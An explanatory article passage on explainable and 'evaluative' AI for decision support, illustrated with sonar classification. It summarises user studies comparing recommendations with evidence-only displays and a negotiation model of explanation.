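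The usual expert terms would not have been enough to explain one of AlphaZero's plans. AlphaZero advanced a pawn near its own king, which left the king more exposed but gained space and opened the position to its advantage. The principle of keeping the king safe would have counted against this strong plan, and the grandmaster who studied it called the pawn advance "not natural". The grandmaster had found none of AlphaZero's plans in four positions illustrating the concept, but later found two in four new ones. The researchers could also link the concept to familiar ideas such as space and recapturing pieces, so experts may be able to describe a new concept partly in words they already have.

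The study is small, and it used different positions before and after training, so some of the gain may have come from easier puzzles. A move counted as correct only if AlphaZero chose it. That is a reasonable standard for chess, where AlphaZero's results have established its strength, but a sonar classifier would first have to be shown to be similarly reliable. If it had learned to recognise fishing vessels by the hum of a harbour pump, crew members who were taught its concepts would learn the same mistake.

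Teaching people where the classifier fails is less ambitious and probably more practical. Mueller describes tutorials that use examples at the limits of a system's ability. For instance, people can often tell that a blurred figure is a person, but blurring can severely impair a classifier. A sonar crew could listen to contacts with increasing background noise and see when the classifier starts to mislabel them. The lesson would need updating with each new version of the classifier, but novices could learn it without knowing what the network had detected.

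### Showing evidence without a recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Tim Miller proposed evaluative AI, which gives people evidence for and against the possibilities they want to consider and leaves the judgement to them. The system may rule out unlikely options, but it doesn't have to recommend an answer. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) contrasts this with the usual "recommend and defend" approach, in which a system gives an answer and then explains why it is right.

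Evaluative AI could suit a case on which experts disagree, because it can show the evidence for each side using experts' constructs. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a similar tool for skin cancer, which uses concepts to show evidence for and against each diagnosis.

The tool measures the weight of evidence, which is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. In the earlier masking example, hearing no trawl noise has a weight of 1 (in base-10 logarithms) in quiet water, but only about 0.05 close to a louder ship. If the features are independent within each class, the display can add their weights.

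*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) tested this approach with 302 people who judged whether house prices were low, medium or high. One group saw the model's recommendation and the evidence for it. Another saw the same evidence without the recommendation, and a third saw the evidence for all three price ranges. The researchers chose 12 houses, six of which the model got wrong.

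| | Recommendation and its evidence | Evidence only | Evidence for every option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

The Brier score penalises people for being confident and wrong, or right and unsure. People scored best when they saw evidence for every option, and they took no longer than with the other displays. The evidence still misled people when it favoured a wrong answer. In a follow-up study, everyone who saw the evidence for all three options gave the same wrong answer for one house.

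The benefit may also depend on how often the model is wrong. Showing people evidence for every option instead of a recommendation reduced their agreement with the model's wrong answers by about 21 percentage points, but also reduced their agreement with its right answers by about 7. If those effects stayed the same for a more accurate model, recommendations would lead to more correct answers once the model was right more than about 76 per cent of the time. The true threshold would be lower, because this calculation assumes that everyone who rejects a wrong answer finds the right one.

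*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no such benefit. Its 375 participants estimated whether four individuals earned more than the median income, with help from a model that was right about 75 per cent of the time. Those who could choose when to see evidence for and against each answer had the worst average Brier score, 0.23, compared with 0.17 for those who saw only a recommendation, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. Only 63 per cent of the participants who could choose looked at both sides of the evidence every time, so some gained little from having it available.

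Evaluative AI may still change which mistakes people make. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. Overall accuracy was similar with and without recommendations, but people who saw recommendations needed less evidence before deciding that the theme was present. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation needed about as much as those without AI. They took 48.5 seconds on average, compared with 28.9 for people who saw only a recommendation.

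The researchers measured this threshold with a quantity called the criterion, which fell by between 0.19 and 0.34 in the groups that saw recommendations. Suppose a sonar operator has to decide whether contacts are merchant vessels, and half of them are really trawlers. An operator with a sensitivity of 2 and a criterion of 0.17 would mistake about 12 per cent of the trawlers for merchant vessels. If the criterion fell by 0.34, to −0.17, that figure would rise to 20 per cent. The operator would miss correspondingly fewer merchant vessels, so overall accuracy would stay at 84 per cent even though the submarine would be in much greater danger. People who knew more about the word task were better at it, but their thresholds shifted just as much.

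These participants were members of the public with no emergency to handle. Mastrianni and colleagues tested 35 medical professionals, who had limited time to decide whether injured children needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. A summary of the patient's information did not significantly improve their decisions compared with having no AI, but the same summary followed by a recommendation did, even though a quarter of the recommendations were wrong. The summary did not set out evidence for and against each choice, so this was not a full test of evaluative AI.

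The recommendation appeared at the end of each case, when most participants had already chosen an answer. Participants changed a wrong answer to the right one 15 times after a correct recommendation, and changed to a wrong answer only twice after an incorrect one. Mastrianni and colleagues suggest that a conflicting recommendation made participants reconsider in a way that the summary did not. A late recommendation may therefore be more useful to a busy sonar analyst than no recommendation.

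### Letting the operator argue back

An operator who doubts a label may want to dispute the classifier's account. Baber and colleagues treat explanation as a negotiation between two parties who may see a situation differently. They distinguish the features each party has noticed (the situation model) from the reasons those features matter (relevance). Either party can try to bring the other's view closer to their own, or challenge it. The examples in the table apply this to sonar.

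| | Reaching agreement | Challenging the account |
|---|---|---|
| Features | The display points out an irregular beat | The analyst replies that the beat comes from another ship |
| Relevance | The display shows how often trawlers have that beat | The analyst asks whether the label would change without it |

Baber and colleagues illustrate the difference with an exercise for intelligence analysts. Witnesses described boxes of "machine parts", "electricals" and white powder. Two analysts could notice the same descriptions and still disagree, because one suspected that "machine parts" and "electricals" were cover stories for the white powder. Pointing to the evidence again would not settle their disagreement, because they interpret it differently.

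Negotiation could help in all four difficult cases. Disagreeing experts could compare the effects of their assumptions, and a novice could ask for an example. If the classifier is more accurate than the analyst, or relies on a feature the analyst can't perceive, the analyst could at least find out whether changing any familiar feature would change the label. But Baber and colleagues found that few systems let people challenge an explanation this way, and they do not report testing one that does.

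Baber and colleagues describe an experiment that suggests giving people a chance to disagree with a computer isn't enough. Participants managing road traffic chose an action, gave a reason and interpreted a chart. They then compared their answers with a computer's and could change their own. They often overlooked that the computer was referring to a different slip road or had misread the chart. Many seemed to treat its answer as something to confirm. Baber and colleagues think this is especially risky when a computer is right more than 80 per cent of the time but not always, because people still have to check each answer closely.

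Negotiation also takes time and can make the machine less independent. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) report in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* that clinicians' input can make an AI's recommendations better or worse. A sonar system could reduce this risk by accepting new evidence from operators but not their preferred labels. It would recalculate if an operator reported that a cargo ship was masking the contact, but it would disregard the operator's opinion that the contact was probably a merchant vessel.
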